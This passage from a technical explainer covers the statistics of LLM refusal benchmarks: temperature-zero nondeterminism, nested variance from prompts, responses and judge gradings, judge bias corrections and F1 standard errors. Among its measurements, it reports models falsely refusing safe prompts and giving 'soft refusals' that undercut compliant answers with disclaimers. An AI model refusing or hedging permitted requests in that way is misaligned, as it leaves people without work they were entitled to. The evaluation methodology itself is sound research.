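The best K for a claim about new prompts also depends on costs. If new prompts cost nothing, a researcher should use every additional response on a new prompt, because that reduces both kinds of variance. When prompts are expensive to write and check, Zhou and colleagues derive the optimum

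K = √((variance within / variance between) × (cost of a prompt / cost of a response))

With the variances estimated above for the refusal models, five responses per prompt would be optimal if a new prompt cost roughly 35 to 60 times as much as generating and grading one response. That ratio is plausible for prompts that people write or check by hand. Zhou and colleagues see a stronger reason for repetition in the fact that two or three responses per prompt are enough to estimate the two variances separately, which is impossible with only one.

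### Why temperature zero does not remove the variation

At a temperature of 1, the software picks each token according to the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favor the most probable tokens. At zero, the software always picks the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding. In theory, the same prompt then always gets the same response and w is zero, but in practice responses still differ.

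This happens because computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. In an example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it first subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

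Servers process requests from several users in batches. The low-level programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, add numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch, so the number of other requests can change the last digits of a token's score. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this can change which token ranks highest when the top two have nearly the same score. Every later token depends on that choice, so the rest of the response may also differ. An identical batch would give an identical result, but users cannot control who else is using the server.

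Thinking Machines, an AI company, ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on a large open Qwen model and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company used kernels that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the fixed order raised the processing time from 26 to 42 seconds.

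Most such differences don't affect a refusal score, because a reworded refusal is still a refusal. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) similarly notes that replacing "the" with "that" need not change whether an answer is correct. Two responses to a prompt get different labels with probability 2p(1 − p), so w is half the share of labels that change between two runs. If 2% change, w is 0.01, less than a third of the estimate for the model with the refusal token.

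In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested three small models at temperature zero and found that 0.51% of an automatic scorer's safety labels changed with the batch conditions. Kadadekar checked 63 candidate cases by hand and judged only 17 to be real changes in behavior, which lowered the estimated rate to about 0.16%. Many of the others were refusals with different wording that the scorer had labeled inconsistently. In a larger comparison of 15 models, the rate ranged from zero to 2.39%.

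Kadadekar also reran 55 cases whose labels had changed before. Of these, 22 changed again with standard kernels, and none changed with kernels that don't depend on batch size. This is good evidence that batching caused the changes, though the 55 cases don't measure how common such changes are.

A low average rate can hide a few very unstable prompts. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Chat, at temperature zero, refused six of 20 identical requests to score a pseudoscientific claim, and three of 20 in a later round. The difference between rounds is well within chance, but both results indicate a refusal probability p far from 0 and 1.

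Larsen found that 9.5% of prompts were unstable across five seeds at temperature zero, compared with 19.6% at a temperature of 1. The first figure is much higher than Kadadekar's. Greedy decoding doesn't use the seed, so Larsen suggests rounding effects as the cause. Having three possible labels and five responses per prompt would raise the temperature-zero figure, as would any inconsistency in the judge's labels.

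### Lowering the temperature changes what is measured

Making responses at temperature zero perfectly reproducible wouldn't make the benchmark a better measure of how a model behaves at a higher temperature. If a model refuses one prompt 70% of the time in normal use and another 30% of the time, greedy decoding will typically produce a refusal every time for the first and an answer every time for the second. These errors won't necessarily cancel in the average.

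The prompts that a model usually refuses matter most for safety. Suppose a model at its normal temperature answers a harmful request one time in ten. Someone who sends the request ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer. At temperature zero, the same model may refuse every time and get a perfect score for that prompt. Broadwater found that models with similar safety scores from a few responses per prompt could have very different failure rates under repeated sampling.

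The average compliance rate can also change with temperature. In Larsen's tests of Llama 3.1 8B, 5.9% of responses across all settings complied fully with the harmful request, but only 3.0% did at the highest temperature, the lowest rate for any temperature. Larsen suspects that the more random responses were often too incoherent to help. If so, the lower rate is weak evidence of safety.

Fixing the random seed avoids this shift, because the responses still come from the model's usual distribution. It makes a run repeatable on the same software and hardware, apart from rounding effects, but the score is still one random draw. Its standard error is the same as without a fixed seed, and estimating it requires responses generated with other seeds.

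## Judge grading: inconsistent verdicts and systematic error

The judge that labels each response can make two kinds of error. It may label the same response a refusal in one grading and an answer in the next, and the resulting variation in the score is grading noise. Or it may make the same kind of mistake every time, such as missing polite refusals. This is judge bias, a systematic disagreement with the label a careful person would give under the benchmark's grading rule. More gradings reduce grading noise but not judge bias.

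### Separating the judge's noise from the model's

Suppose a benchmark has n prompts, the model gives K responses to each, and the judge grades each response J times. Every grading scores 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer. The average of all nKJ scores has the variance

variance of the score = P/n + R/(nK) + G/(nKJ)

P is the variance between prompts, R is the variance between responses to the same prompt, and G is the variance between gradings of the same response. Statisticians call this design nested because each grading belongs to one response and each response to one prompt. Adding prompts reduces all three terms, adding responses per prompt reduces the R and G terms, and adding gradings per response reduces only the G term. For a claim about a fixed set of prompts, the P term drops out. With one grading per response, repeated generation measures R + G, which is the within-prompt variance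 w.

To estimate G, one can grade every response twice and, as for w, halve the share of labels that change. If 1% change, G is 0.005. For Jain and colleagues' model with the refusal token, w was about 0.033, which would leave 0.028 for R. On the 1,379 CoCoNot prompts, these values (G is invented) give the following standard deviations for the refusal rate:

| Responses per prompt | Gradings per response | Standard deviation (points) |
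| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.21 |

Five gradings of one response barely help, while one grading each of five responses cuts the standard deviation by more than half.

The same score has three valid standard errors, depending on what the researcher repeats. If the researcher keeps the responses and only regrades them, the standard error is √(G/n), or 0.19 points in this example. If the researcher also generates new responses, it is √((R + G)/n), or 0.49 points. With new prompts as well, the standard deviation of the share of correct responses would be about 0.75 points for the model in the count table.

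Setting the judge's temperature to zero makes G nearly zero, but it doesn't make the labels more accurate. It can cause the judge to repeat on every run an error it would otherwise make only occasionally, just as greedy decoding can with the model's responses.

### How much regrading changes a score

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, measured grading noise. Their benchmark has 9,045 questions that ask for a list of facts, such as the songs by one singer that received a particular nomination. The open model GPT-OSS-120B acts as the judge, comparing each item with a reference list, and every question gets an F1 score between 0 and 1. They had the judge grade the same responses from three Claude models five times at a temperature of 0.7.

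The average scores hardly changed across the five gradings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest range, from 0.2794 to 0.2811, a difference of 0.0017. Yet 10% to 14% of the questions, depending on the model, did not get the same score every time. The changes went in both directions and mostly canceled out over thousands of questions.

A range of 0.0017 across five gradings suggests a standard deviation of about 0.0007. With 1,379 questions instead of 9,045, the standard deviation would be 2.6 times as large, or 0.0019, close to the limit of 0.002 in *Refusal Tokens*. Refusal labels could be noisier than list scores, because a changed label moves a prompt's score by a full point, while a changed list item usually moves it by a fraction. If 12% of refusal labels differed across five gradings, the refusal rate on 1,379 prompts would have a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points from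 grading alone.

The available evidence suggests that refusal labels change less often than that. In an October 2026 revision of the study, which lists AdvBench and HarmBench, not BeaverTails, as the sources of its prompts, Larsen looked for cases where a model had produced exactly the same text more than once. Any difference between the labels of such responses must come from the judge, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which ran at its default temperature of 1. The judge gave different labels to 0.44% of pairs of identical responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% of those from Qwen2.5 7B.

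These rates put G at no more than 0.0022 for Llama and 0.018 for Qwen. (Larsen's judge had three labels, and changes between "partial" and "comply" would not affect a refusal rate.) On 1,379 prompts, the standard deviation from grading would be at most 0.13 percentage points for Llama and 0.36 for Qwen. Grading noise therefore varies with the model being graded, so a researcher can't measure it once for a judge and reuse the result for every model.

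Identical responses are also unrepresentative. Short stock refusals are more likely to repeat word for word than long, hedged responses, and they are probably easier to label, so Larsen's rates may understate the noise for the remaining responses.

The same check shows that the judge caused some of the instability at temperature zero. The label for Qwen2.5 7B changed across seeds on 81 prompts. On nine of those, all five responses were identical, so the judge alone caused the change. Nine is a minimum, because the judge may also have caused changes where the wording differed slightly.

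*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used the full nested design on a question-answering test, with three responses per prompt and three gradings per response. Each grading was the majority verdict of three judges. The standard deviation from new responses was 1.6 to 3.1 times that from regrading, depending on the model. The benchmark doesn't test refusals, but the result supports the same allocation as the table above, which favors collecting more responses over grading the same ones more times.

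### Consistent judges can still be wrong

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) shows that a judge's consistency is weak evidence that its verdicts can be trusted. The paper studies judges that choose the better of two responses. On one test, MT-Bench, the small model Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent of the judges listed. Its agreement with itself across repeated runs was 0.992, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Repeating a comparison in the same order cannot reveal whether the order affects the verdict, and when the researchers swapped the two responses, Qwen's verdict changed for 18.9% of items. On a harder test, JudgeBench, its self-agreement was 0.979 and its verdict changed for 36.7% of items.

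Refusal judges usually see one response at a time, so the order of responses can't bias them in this way. A simple test is to have two judges label the same responses. Larsen gave Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku the same instructions and had them label 35,040 responses from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Both gave valid labels for 35,005 of them.

| Haiku's label | Llama: refuse | Llama: partial | Llama: comply | All responses |
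| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse | 27,933 | 197 | 6 | 28,136 |
| Partial | 1,580 | 1,842 | 532 | 3,954 |
| Comply | 940 | 558 | 1,417 | 2,915 |
| All responses | 30,453 | 2,597 | 1,955 | 35,005 |

The judges graded the same responses and agreed on 89.1% of them. Llama classified 87.0% of the full set as refusals and Haiku 80.4%, a gap of 6.6 points.

Grading noise can't explain this gap. The judges disagreed about whether 2,723 responses were refusals. If each disagreement had been equally likely to go either way, the two refusal totals would typically have differed by about 50 responses, or 0.15 percentage points. Instead, Llama labeled the response a refusal in 2,520 of the 2,723 cases. With this many responses, either judge's refusal rate would have a very small standard error, yet at least one of the two rates must be several points off.

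If partial responses count as refusals, the rates in the table rise to 94.4% for Llama and 91.7% for Haiku, and the gap between the judges shrinks to 2.7 points. Larsen had no human labels, so the table doesn't show which judge is more accurate.

ListQA shows a similar contrast between noise and bias. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran had four judges grade the responses of Claude Opus 4.6, and the scores ranged from 0.345 to 0.362. This 0.017 range is ten times the largest range found when a single judge repeated its grading. In a separate check against human graders, the usual judge was too strict with all three models tested, by 0.014 to 0.028.

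Using several judges can reduce the effect of their individual biases. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) derives a variance formula like the one above, with an added term for differences between judges. This term shrinks as the number of different judges increases and disappears when every judge on a chosen panel takes part, but it does not depend on the number of prompts or responses. In the paper's experiments, five models rated one another's responses to 80 MT-Bench questions on a scale from 1 to 10. Qwen2.5 7B tied for first place when it judged itself but came last on the panel's average score. With one response and one judge per question, differences between judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance in the scores.

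Zhu and colleagues recommend rotating the judges so that each grades an equal share of the responses, which keeps the total number of gradings the same as with one judge. In their simulated evaluations with five gradings per question, a single judge put a different model first than the full panel did 51% of the time. Rotation reduced this to 20%. The judges were rating quality, which leaves more room for taste than labeling refusals does. Rotation also can't remove a bias that all the judges share, such as mistaking a polite refusal for an answer, because the method treats the panel's average as correct.

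*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) suggests that researchers who use only one judge report how the score changes under other reasonable choices of judge and scoring method. These choices are fixed within a study, so their effect does not average out over repeated runs, and a standard error computed from those runs does not include it.

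### Soft refusals and the definition of refusal

Judges disagree most about responses that are hard to classify. *DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) asked four models to write misleading rhetoric, such as a personal attack on someone who had made a factual claim. Two judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, checked 23,981 responses for explicit refusals and for "soft refusals", in which the model complies but adds disclaimers that undercut its answer.

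The judges agreed on 98.9% of the labels for explicit refusal and 94.7% of those for soft refusal. The second figure is much less impressive than it looks. Only about 5% of responses were soft refusals, and two judges who each picked 5% at random would agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two judges' agreement score was 0.97 for explicit refusals and 0.45 for soft ones. If each judge found soft refusals in 5% of responses, a score of 0.45 would mean that when one judge found a soft refusal, the other agreed only about half the time.

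Kanke also reports Gwet's AC1, a statistic less sensitive to rare labels, as 0.94 for soft refusals. That high value mostly reflects agreement on the many responses that clearly are not soft refusals. Agreement on the positive cases is more relevant for a benchmark that has to count soft refusals.

The definition of refusal can change which model refuses more. Claude Opus 4.7 explicitly refused 47.3% of the requests and GPT-5.5 explicitly refused 52.8%. Another 24.6% of Claude's responses were soft refusals, compared with 1.7% of GPT-5.5's. Counting both kinds, Claude refused 71.9% and GPT-5.5 refused 54.5%. Kanke had no human labels and treats the soft-refusal rates as provisional, but judge error alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap between them.

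People and judges also disagree about hard cases. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) checked its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, against human labels. The two agreed on 91% of 80 responses when the question was whether the model had fulfilled a dangerous request, but on only 79% of 104 when the question was whether it had refused a benign one. The researchers deliberately sampled from prompts on which the judge had rated two similar models differently. Agreement is probably higher on ordinary responses, but prompts like these determine which of two similar models scores better.

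A judge's label can also depend on how a response is worded. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) tested six judges on paraphrased and translated versions of the same responses. For refusal, the judges' self-agreement across paraphrases was only low to moderate. Regrading the same text does not reveal this inconsistency.

### How Jain and colleagues checked their judge

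Jain and colleagues labeled 150 randomly chosen responses by hand, following CoCoNot's grading rules, and compared their labels with those of their judge, Llama 3.1 70B. The labels differed on 13 responses, for an agreement rate of about 91%. A similar check on a second test set, about events after the model's training data ends, found about 95% agreement.

The agreement rate is estimated from a sample of 150, so its standard error is √(0.913 × 0.087/150) = 0.023, and its 95% Wilson interval runs from 85.7% to 94.9%. The judge's error rate is therefore uncertain by several percentage points, but Jain and colleagues report F1 to a tenth of a point.

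The direction of the errors matters more than their number. In 12 of the 13 cases, the judge labeled a response as an answer when the rules classified it as a refusal. If errors were equally likely in both directions, a split at least this uneven would happen about 0.3% of the time, so the judge is biased toward missing refusals. It missed refusals in 8% of all sampled responses (standard error 2.2 points), and rerunning the benchmark would reproduce the bias each time.

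All 12 were qualified answers, and Jain and colleagues' own instructions may have caused the errors. They added a rule to CoCoNot's judge prompt that a response counts as answered if it "starts with a sentence with a disclaimer and provides an answer". They say they chose this rule after an internal debate, partly because a disclaimer does not make a harmful answer safe. The rule is sensible, but it seems to conflict with the CoCoNot rules they used for the hand labels. If all 12 responses fit the new rule, the judge graded them as instructed, and agreement under those instructions would have been 149 out of 150.

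This judge therefore has either a large bias or almost none, depending on which definition of refusal is right. The choice also affects the score. Suppose a tenth of the responses labeled as answers in the count table began with a disclaimer, or about 7 of the 68 missed refusals and 33 of the 329 answers to contrast prompts. If these counted as refusals, the model would have 939 correct refusals, 61 missed ones and 83 false ones, and F1 would fall from 0.940 to 0.929. If only the 7 missed refusals were relabeled, F1 would rise to 0.944. Either change is at least as large as many of the differences between finetuning recipes that readers may compare when scores are reported to three decimal places.

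The check is also limited because the 150 responses came from a baseline that Jain and colleagues describe only as Llama-3 with UltraChat, a general collection of conversations. This baseline probably had no refusal training. Jain and colleagues note that refusals in CoCoNot's training data are clear-cut and rarely mix disclaimers with answers, so models finetuned on that data may produce fewer ambiguous responses. The judge could then grade those models more accurately than the baseline, which would make their scores more reliable but distort any comparison with the baseline.

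### Correcting a refusal rate for judge errors

If the judge's error rates are known, one can correct for them. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges.

The method needs two rates. Sensitivity, s, is the share of true refusals that the judge labels as refusals. Specificity, c, is the share of true answers that it labels as answers. If the true refusal rate is θ, the judge will on average report the rate

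p = θs + (1 − θ)(1 − c)

The first part comes from refusals it recognizes and the second from answers it mistakes for refusals. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

θ = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

For example, suppose a model responds to 1,000 prompts it should refuse, and the judge labels 800 of the responses as refusals. In a separate calibration set labeled by a person, the judge labeled 90 of 100 true refusals and 95 of 100 true answers correctly. The corrected refusal rate is (0.80 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.75/0.85, or 88.2%, more than eight points above the uncorrected 80%.

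The same judge would overstate a low refusal rate. If the model truly refused 10% of the contrast prompts, the measured rate would be 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 13.5%. The bias is upward when θ is below (1 − c)/(2 − s − c), which is one third here, and downward when θ is above it. Good models refuse most of the prompts they should and few contrast prompts, so an imperfect judge will tend to make them look worse on both.

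The corrected rate has a larger standard error than the uncorrected one, because the judge's error rates are also estimates. With m₁ true refusals and m₀ true answers in the calibration set, Lee and colleagues give the variance as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

In the example, the corrected rate has a standard error of 3.5 points, compared with 1.3 for the uncorrected rate. About 80% of the variance comes from uncertainty about sensitivity. Even with unlimited prompts, the standard error would be 3.1 points. To reduce sensitivity's contribution to 0.2 points, the refusal-rate equivalent of the 0.002 in *Refusal Tokens*, a person would have to label about 24,000 true refusals.

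For the 95% interval, Lee and colleagues first adjust the counts, in the same spirit as the Wilson interval. They add 1.92 refusals and 1.92 answers to the test results, and one correct and one incorrect label to each half of the calibration set. They then recompute θ and the variance, and shift the center by

2 × 1.96² × [θ × s(1 − s)/m₁ − (1 − θ) × c(1 − c)/m₀]

where m₁ and m₀ include the added labels. In the example this moves the center up by 0.6 points, and the interval runs from 82.3% to 96.5%. The usual interval for the uncorrected rate, 77.5% to 82.5%, is much narrower and doesn't contain the corrected estimate.

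Lee and colleagues also show how to use the hand labels more efficiently. A researcher can run a small pilot to estimate which kind of error adds more to the uncertainty, then collect more calibration examples to measure that error. In the example, the best split of 200 labels would be about 182 refusals and 18 answers, which would lower the standard error to 2.8 points.

This correction requires sensitivity and specificity, which can't be worked out from an overall agreement rate alone. Jain and colleagues don't say how many of their 150 responses were refusals. If 100 were, and the thirteenth error was an answer labeled as a refusal, sensitivity would be 88/100, or 88%, and specificity 49/50, or 98%. If only 50 were, sensitivity would be 38/50, or 76%, with the same 91% agreement.

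### When the judge makes different errors on different models

Applying the 88% and 98% rates to the model in the count table gives an impossible corrected refusal rate of 106%. The judge labeled 93.2% of that model's responses to the 1,000 prompts as refusals, and (0.932 + 0.98 − 1)/0.86 = 1.06. A judge that recognized only 88% of refusals would be very unlikely to label that many responses as refusals, even if the model had refused every prompt. At least one of the assumed error rates must be wrong for this model, even if both are right for the baseline.

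Lee and colleagues' method allows the share of refusals to differ between the calibration set and the test, but it assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. This means that the judge's labels depend only on whether a response is truly a refusal, not on which model wrote it. If so, one calibration set would be enough for all the models in a study. Fiedler (2026) argues in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that this assumption often fails, and that the correction can then make a comparison worse.

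Suppose model A refuses 88% of the prompts it should and model B refuses 90%. The judge has a specificity of 95% for both, but it recognizes 95% of A's refusals and only 90% of B's, perhaps because B declines more politely. The measured refusal rates are then 84.2% for A and 81.5% for B, so the better model looks worse. Correcting both rates with the error rates measured on A gives 88% for A and 85% for B, which widens A's false lead from 2.7 points to 3.

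Fiedler found a much more extreme case in real data. He compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test with known answers. Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 points higher. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded the responses, and Fiedler estimated the difference in several ways (in points, with 95% intervals):

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
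| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| Prediction-powered inference | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

Correcting for judge error with the same error rates for every model made the wrong result larger, and the intervals still excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the intervals were too wide to be useful.

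The size of the problem depends on Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The index is the denominator of the correction, so a small value magnifies every error in the numerator. At 0, the judge's labels carry no information. Mistral Large's index was only 0.09 on Gemma's responses and 0.38 on Qwen's. Judging biology answers is much harder than spotting refusals, and the index in the refusal example above was 0.85 or more, so a refusal benchmark is unlikely to be distorted by 30 points. But recipes often differ by only one or two points, and a small difference in the judge's sensitivity is enough to reverse a gap of that size.

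Evidence suggests that safety judges' accuracy depends on the model being graded. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, compared two judges of harmful content on more than five million responses and found that the gap between the judges' results varied by up to 24 points depending on the model. The gap varied substantially even among four models derived from Mistral 7B, so finetuning alone can evidently change how well a judge works.

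Jain and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge responses on XSTest. A model with a separate refusal token for each category appeared to refuse 12.0% of the safe prompts, compared with 16.4% for the model with a single token. When they read the responses behind the difference, they found that the model with separate tokens had sometimes declined for a reason unrelated to safety, and GPT-4 had counted this as compliance. Some of the apparent reduction in false refusals was therefore a change in how the model worded them.

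Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's index for each model and the difference between the models' indices, all with intervals. A large difference is a clear warning that a shared correction may be biased, but a small one doesn't rule out bias, since higher sensitivity and lower specificity can cancel in the index while still biasing the correction. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and their indices didn't clearly differ, yet the shared correction favored Qwen by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other.

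Prediction-powered inference, the last method in the table, starts from human labels instead of from the judge. A person labels a random sample of responses from the model under test. The estimate is

human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all responses − judge's rate in the sample)

The second part adjusts for any difference between the share of responses the judge labels as refusals in the sample and in the full set. Suppose a person finds refusals in 88% of 200 responses, while the judge finds them in 79% of the same 200 and in 80% of the full 1,000. With a weight of λ = 0.55, the estimate is 0.88 + 0.55 × (0.80 − 0.79), or 88.6%. The judge's bias affects both of its rates equally, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. λ is chosen to minimize the estimate's variance, and it gets smaller as the judge gets worse. If the judge is useless, λ is zero and the estimate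 uses only the human labels.

Under the error rates from the earlier example, 200 randomly chosen hand labels would give a standard error of about 1.8 points with this method and 2.8 points with the Rogan–Gladen correction. Using the hand labels alone would give 2.3 points, so in this example the Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than not using a judge.

The disadvantage is that every model needs its own hand-labeled sample. Fiedler shows that if several models share one sample, λ must equal 1 divided by Youden's index to avoid bias, which turns the method into the Rogan–Gladen correction, with all its problems. Lee and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference can also be biased if the labeled responses differ systematically from those in the test. Researchers can avoid this by drawing the sample at random from the test responses. Even then, the method can overestimate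 a difference, as it did by about ten points in the biology comparison, although it got the direction right.

Beyer and colleagues advise checking about 100 responses by hand for every new method. That is enough to notice a judge that fails badly on one model, but it would often miss a 5-point difference in the judge's accuracy between two models. If the judge is right about 91% of the time, the measured difference has a standard error of 4 points with 100 responses from each model.

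## From refusal rates to the standard error of F1

The standard errors so far rely on a refusal rate being an average of one value per prompt. F1 is not such an average, because a single prompt has no F1 score and the effect of relabeling one response depends on the rest of the count table. ListQA is an exception, since its score is a mean of per-question F1 scores and the ordinary formula works. Formulas for proportions, such as the Wilson interval, don't apply directly to F1. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) notes that these formulas are valid only for accuracy among the measures it studied. Entering an F1 of 0.940 and 1,379 prompts into the binomial formula gives a standard error of 0.0064, which is about a fifth too large in this case.

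The solution is to treat F1 as a function of two refusal rates, each of which is an ordinary average.

### The slopes of F1

Suppose a benchmark has P prompts to refuse and N contrast prompts, and the model refuses a share r of the former and f of the latter. It then makes Pr correct refusals and Nf false ones, and

F1 = 2Pr / (Pr + P + Nf)

The denominator, D, is the number of refusals plus the number of prompts to refuse. For the count table in the running case, D is 982 + 1,000 = 1,982. Differentiating F1 gives its slopes, which show how fast it changes with each rate:

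slope for r = 2P(P + Nf)/D² = 2 × 1,000 × 1,050/1,982² = 0.535

slope for f = −2PrN/D² = −2 × 932 × 379/1,982² = −0.180

One more percentage point of correct refusals raises F1 by 0.0053, and one more point of false refusals lowers it by 0.0018. Most of the difference comes from the class sizes, because a point represents ten of the prompts that should be refused but only about four of the contrast prompts. Each missed refusal lowers F1 by 0.00053, almost the same as the 0.00047 for each false refusal.

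The delta method uses the slopes to convert the standard errors of the rates into a standard error for F1. It replaces the curved function with a straight line near the observed rates, which gives

SE(F1) = √((0.535 × SE(r))² + (0.180 × SE(f))²)

The linear approximation is accurate enough here. If r rose by two standard errors, to 94.8%, the approximation would give an F1 of 0.9490, compared with 0.9489 from the exact formula. The standard error includes no term for correlation between r and f because they come from different prompts. A disturbance that affected a whole run could still correlate them, but its effects on F1 would partly cancel. If both rates rose by one percentage point, F1 would rise by only 0.0035.

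### An error budget for a score of 0.940

For one run on a new sample of prompts, the binomial standard errors are 0.0080 for r and 0.0174 for f. Multiplying them by the slopes gives 0.0043 and 0.0031. The square root of the sum of their squares is the standard error of F1, 0.0053. The 95% interval for F1 runs from 0.930 to 0.951.

Splitting this figure into prompt noise and generation noise requires the within-prompt variance, w, which is about 0.033 under the even-spread assumption. If w is the same in both classes, generation noise contributes a standard error of 0.0035 to a single run and 0.0016 to the mean of five. Subtracting the single-run generation variance from the total variance leaves a standard error of 0.0040 for prompt noise.

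| What someone repeats | Standard error of F1 | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grading only, same responses | 0.0014 | G = 0.005 (invented) |
| Responses and grading, one run | 0.0035 | w = 0.033 in both classes |
| Responses and grading, mean of five runs | 0.0016 | same |
| Prompts, with unlimited runs on each sample | 0.0040 | same, and prompts are independent draws |
| Prompts, responses and grading, mean of five runs | 0.0043 | same |
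| Prompts, responses and grading, one run | 0.0053 | prompts are independent draws |

The even spread can't be exactly right for this model. If 19.5% of the prompts it should refuse were unsettled, with refusal probabilities averaging one half, it would answer at least 9.8% of all the prompts it should refuse, but it answers only 6.8%. The result barely depends on the even spread, though. For any distribution, w is between 0.026 and 0.035, and a changed label moves F1 by about 0.0005 in either class, so it hardly matters which class the unsettled prompts belong to. The generation noise of a single run is between 0.0028 and 0.0037 even in the extreme cases. A greater concern is that the agreement rate used to calculate w may belong to a different checkpoint.

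If the limit of 0.002 in *Refusal Tokens* does apply, it fits the mean of four or more runs but not the result of one run. One run would meet the limit only if five responses agreed on about 95% of prompts.

The published rates probably come from single runs, with one response per prompt and an occasional missing label. Across their models and settings, Jain and colleagues report seven different refusal rates for CoCoNot's smallest category, which has an inferred 82 prompts. Each rate is a whole number of refusals out of 82 or 81. For example, 0.878 is 72/82 and 0.852 is 69/81. Averages over five runs would mostly fall between such fractions. Single runs with missing labels would also explain the false refusal rate of 13.3%, which is 50 out of 377.

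So the generation noise in the published 0.940 is probably closer to 0.0035 than to 0.002. Jain and colleagues may have measured the standard error of a mean and applied it to scores from single runs. Their estimate may also have been low by chance. If the true standard deviation is 0.0035, an estimate from five runs will fall below 0.002 about 14% of the time.

More prompts would reduce the values in every row of the table. The benchmark would need about 9,600 prompts, seven times as many as it has, for a single run to have a standard error of 0.002 including prompt noise.

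The budget leaves out judge bias and training-seed noise, the variation between models trained by the same recipe with different random seeds. A judge that overlooks 1% of the model's refusals would lower r by 0.93 points and f by 0.13 points. Based on the slopes, this would reduce F1 by almost 0.005, which is about as large as the standard error from all the random sources in the table.

### Resampling whole prompts

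The bootstrap gives a standard error without any derivatives. It treats the prompts in the benchmark as a stand-in for the population and draws new benchmarks from them. Miller considers it unnecessary for ordinary averages but makes an exception for complicated estimators, and F1 qualifies. For a refusal benchmark, the procedure is:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts at random from the 1,000 prompts to refuse, putting each one back before the next draw. Some prompts will appear several times and others not at all.
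2. Draw 379 contrast prompts from the 379 in the same way.
3. Keep every response and every label that belongs to a drawn prompt. If a prompt appears twice, count all of its responses twice.
4. Compute r, f and F1 for this new dataset.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 10,000 times.

The standard deviation of the 10,000 F1 scores is the standard error, and their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles form a 95% interval.

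Drawing whole prompts matters when each has several responses. With five runs, a bootstrap that drew the 6,895 responses individually would give a standard error of about 0.0024, but the correct figure for new prompts is 0.0043. If the prompts come in groups, such as paraphrases of one request, the researcher should draw whole groups for the same reason.

Steps 1 and 2 keep the classes separate because CoCoNot's class sizes are fixed by design. Drawing 1,379 prompts from the combined list would let the mix of classes vary from one dataset to the next and raise the standard error slightly, to 0.0055.

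For a claim about these particular prompts, one can keep every prompt and resample only its responses. With K responses per prompt, this gives (K − 1)/K of the correct variance on average, so the correction for five responses is to multiply the standard error by √(5/4), or about 1.12. With one response per prompt, every resample is identical, and the method wrongly gives a standard error of zero.

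The bootstrap is also unreliable on small benchmarks. In simulations with 3 to 100 items, Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for F1 contained the true score too rarely. If a small test contains no errors, every resampled dataset is also error-free, so the interval has zero width. This is not a concern for the running case, which has 118 errors among 1,379 responses.

### Other intervals for F1

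Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, derive intervals from a related proportion. If we ignore the true negatives, 1,050 responses remain in the count table, of which 932 are correct refusals. That share, called F*, is 0.888, and F1 = 2F*/(1 + F*). Because F* is a proportion, it has a Wilson interval, and converting both ends gives an interval for F1. In the running case this is 0.929 to 0.950. Unlike the delta-method interval, it can't extend above 1 or shrink to a point. Lam and colleagues also give the standard error in closed form:

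SE(F1) = √(F1(1 − F1)(2 − F1)² / (2(TP + FP + FN)))

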